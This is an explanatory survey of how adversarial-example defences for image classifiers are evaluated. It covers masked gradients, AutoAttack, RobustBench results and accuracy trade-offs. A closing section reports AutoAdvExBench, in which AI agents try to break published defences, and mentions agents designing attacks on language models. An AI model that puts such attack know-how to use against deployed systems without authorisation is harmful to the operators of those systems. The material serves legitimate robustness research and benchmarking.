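Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, and none of the six kept more than 9% accuracy on its own, without adversarial training added. (Later papers count the broken defences differently: Carlini and colleagues give eight and Talluri gives seven.)

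In 2020, Tramèr and others broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. This result was arguably more worrying because these defences came after the 2018 paper and their developers had generally tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Those attacks were too weak, often because they left out or mishandled the part of the defence that mattered.

One of the thirteen defences was k-winners-take-all, in which each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can change which outputs are largest and make the network's output jump, so its gradient is a poor guide for an attack. RobustBench lists a network of this kind with a clean accuracy of 79.28%. The standard suite of attacks reduces its accuracy to 18.50%, and one run of APGD with 30 restarts of the Square attack reduces it to 7.40%. On a different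 network with the same defence, the adaptive attack by Tramèr and others reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

### AutoAttack

An adaptive attack takes expertise and time, and two researchers will design different ones for the same defence. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to give every model the same test, with no settings to choose. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy;
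2. the targeted version of APGD, with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR);
3. the targeted version of FAB;
4. the Square attack.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, demonstrate the procedure with a reduced version on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 of them correctly. APGD with cross-entropy changed 19 of those labels, and untargeted APGD with DLR changed one of the remaining 27, which left a robust accuracy of 26 out of 50, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same network left 58%. (On the full test set, AutoAttack leaves 59.53%, so 50 images give only a rough estimate.)

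The four attacks complement each other because they tend to fail on different models. The cross-entropy loss works poorly when a model is extremely confident, which is where the DLR loss helps most. FAB searches for the nearest boundary instead of the highest loss and needs no step size, so it can succeed where both versions of APGD get stuck. But all three attacks use gradients and can fail together when a defence masks the gradients. The Square attack uses only the model's scores. If it succeeds on many images that the other three failed on, the gradients were probably misleading.

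Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from published papers. According to Talluri's summary, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack seems to miss very little on ordinary adversarially trained networks. For eleven of the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, the developers' own evaluation added another attack, which aims at several wrong classes in turn, and this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the extra attack also follows gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples as AutoAttack. Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and others that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models.

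### What a fixed suite misses

The standard version of AutoAttack assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same image. A randomised defence violates this assumption, and testing it with one random draw per image can make it look far too strong. Suppose each draw has a 20% chance of giving an altered image a wrong label. A single test would usually count the image as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

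Diffusion purification is a prominent defence of this kind. It adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. Talluri reports that Kassis and others found that its robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and used enough random samples.

Some defences adapt at test time, for example by running an optimisation on each image before classifying it. An attacker has to anticipate how the defence will respond, which a fixed suite of attacks cannot do. Croce and others examined nine of these defences in 2022 and found that none was significantly more robust than a model that does not adapt.

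Adding even a small component to a trained network can make AutoAttack overestimate its robustness. MeanSparse, for example, suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and another defence adds a neural differential equation. The table compares RobustBench's figures for networks with and without such a component, including one from its CIFAR-100 list. All figures are for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

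| Component and dataset | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (another network) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential equation, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every component appeared to raise robustness by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but under better attacks that were still simple, every network was slightly less robust with the component than without it. For MeanSparse, researchers ran APGD with BPDA. For the differential equation, they added adversarial examples made on the original network to those from AutoAttack.

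The difficulty remains. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a component that classifies an image by its distance to a typical example of each class, and updates these examples using the network's predictions for the current batch of images. A tiny perturbation can change a prediction and make the output jump. Wang acknowledges that standard gradient attacks would make this defence look more robust than it is, and so attacks several differentiable stand-ins for it, including the original classifier, alongside AutoAttack. This is a better test than AutoAttack alone, but the defender again designed it, as in many of the papers whose defences were broken in 2020. Attacks by other researchers would be more convincing.

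### RobustBench and its current leaders

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to models from published papers and ranks the results. Croce and colleagues admit a defence only if it meets three conditions:

- its gradients with respect to the image are not generally zero;
- its forward pass involves no randomness;
- it runs no optimisation loop when it classifies an image.

The RobustBench paper argues that defences outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, apart from some with provable guarantees. It also argues that a standard suite can accurately measure the robustness of defences within the limits in most cases. The MeanSparse results suggest that the limits exclude most, but not all, defences that hinder attacks without adding much robustness. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust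 accuracy found for each.

Four combinations of dataset, norm and budget each have a separate list, and other lists cover ordinary image corruption, such as fog. The table gives the leaders. The CIFAR-10 entry for L∞ comes from an April 2026 copy of the list, and the L2 and ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Dataset and budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
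|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 trained on synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% (AutoAttack only) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | MeanSparse on Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) |

The last two figures are probably too high, because AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of all three MeanSparse networks in the earlier table by 2 to 3 points. Another model may be the most robust on those lists.

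The CIFAR-10 list gives an ordinary network a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The network from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper has 87.14% and 44.04%, so the best robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since then. Part of the rise came from more training data, as the leading network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. The best robust accuracy is getting closer to the limit of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from their study with people.

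Progress on the list has slowed or moved elsewhere; according to Bunzel, its newest model dates from 2024. The ImageNet list provides little evidence about training on very large datasets, because 29 of its 30 models used no extra data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that a very large vision transformer, trained on the web dataset DataComp-1B, substantially exceeded the previous ImageNet records under AutoAttack.

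### What robustness costs in accuracy

Robustness papers usually compare a new model's clean accuracy with that of earlier robust models, which doesn't show how much the defence reduces accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the averages. The last column includes only models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture, and the number of these models is in brackets.

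| List | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points (41) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points (9) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points (10) |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points (30) |

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and more training data. Bunzel tried to exclude models with extra data, but the filter evidently failed, because the best ImageNet accuracy was still the 91.0% scored by CoCa, which its developers had pretrained on billions of images.

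The accuracy gap between a robust model and an ordinary one with the same architecture is more informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training either. The ordinary models' accuracies come from different projects with different training methods, and many robust models were trained on synthetic images that weren't used to train the ordinary ones. For ImageNet, Bunzel mostly used accuracies from older training recipes, which probably makes the gap look too small. About half of the full set of architecture comparisons substitute a related architecture. The substitute for WideResNet-70-16 is a much smaller network with an accuracy of 95.34%, below the 96.0% given for WideResNet-28-10, so this comparison probably understates the loss of accuracy too.

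The best robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model. The top CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, 2.3 points below that of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. Two entries on the list combine a robust network with a more accurate one, and reach a clean accuracy of about 95.2% with a robust accuracy of 68% to 70%. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models average only 74.9% clean accuracy.

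### Robustness across several norms

A high rank on an L∞ leaderboard does not guarantee robustness to other types of perturbation, as Croce and Hein found when they ran L1 attacks on a network trained for L∞ robustness.

Talluri tried to measure this failure on ten networks from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. Talluri reports that their robust accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst of several norms than under L∞ alone, and that they were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

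These numbers are not reliable. The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the body gives that gap as 11.2 points. For three of the ten networks, the paper's robust accuracy differs from the one on the RobustBench leaderboard. For example, the paper gives 71.07% for a network by Pang and others that RobustBench lists at 63.35%. The L1 test used only the elastic-net attack, with budgets up to 10, so it may have missed many adversarial examples within the usual budget of 12. Croce and Hein also found that L1 is the weak point, and their measurements are better evidence of the size of the drop.

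Talluri also describes MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and others tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. This result depends heavily on how strong the strongest attacks are, because a large enough perturbation defeats any model.

### AI agents that attack defences

AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can re-evaluate defences unaided, as researchers did in 2018 and 2020. Carlini and colleagues started from over 600,000 research papers and narrowed them to 211 with varied defences and public code. After hours of work on each, they could get the code from only 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

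The agent gets the defence's code, a working forward pass, a budget and 1,000 images. It can use any method, but must return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend this to an iterated attack. The table shows for how many of the 51 real defences each model completed each step.

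| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Usable gradients | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterated attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Average robust accuracy | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

Without any attack, the average accuracy would be 85.8%. Many failures had more to do with software than with adversarial examples. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 rewritten course defences. Masked gradients were also an obstacle. Adaptive attacks require working around them, but when misleading gradients made an iterated attack fail, the agent never found the right fix.

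Later models did better. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and several agents together broke 37%. These results are from mid-2025 and are a poor guide to what current AI agents can do, because agents have improved a great deal since.

An agent could match the best human attackers and still score below 100% if the benchmark contains networks that are too robust to count as broken. Mądry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under the best known attack, just above the threshold of half its clean accuracy (87.14%). The current leader on CIFAR-10 is much further above the threshold.

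Agents can also invent general attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty existing ones.

The main argument for relying on a fixed suite is that adaptive attacks take too much expert time, but automated attack design weakens that argument. In the first AutoAdvExBench tests, running the AI models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Leaderboard maintainers could afford to run an agent on every new entry and record the lowest accuracy its attacks produce. A successful attack is equally good evidence whether a person or an agent designed it, because anyone can check the altered images.

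Comparisons between defences would become harder to interpret, though. A defence with tidy, modern code may look weaker than one with old and confusing code only because the agent could get the tidy code to run. The result also depends on the agent's model, its instructions and the number of attempts, which can all differ between two entries on the same list. A fair comparison would run the same agent on every defence with the same limit on computation, and keep AutoAttack as a fixed reference. Comparing attacks would need the same care, because an attack that an agent has refined over hundreds of trials may beat an older one through better tuning alone.
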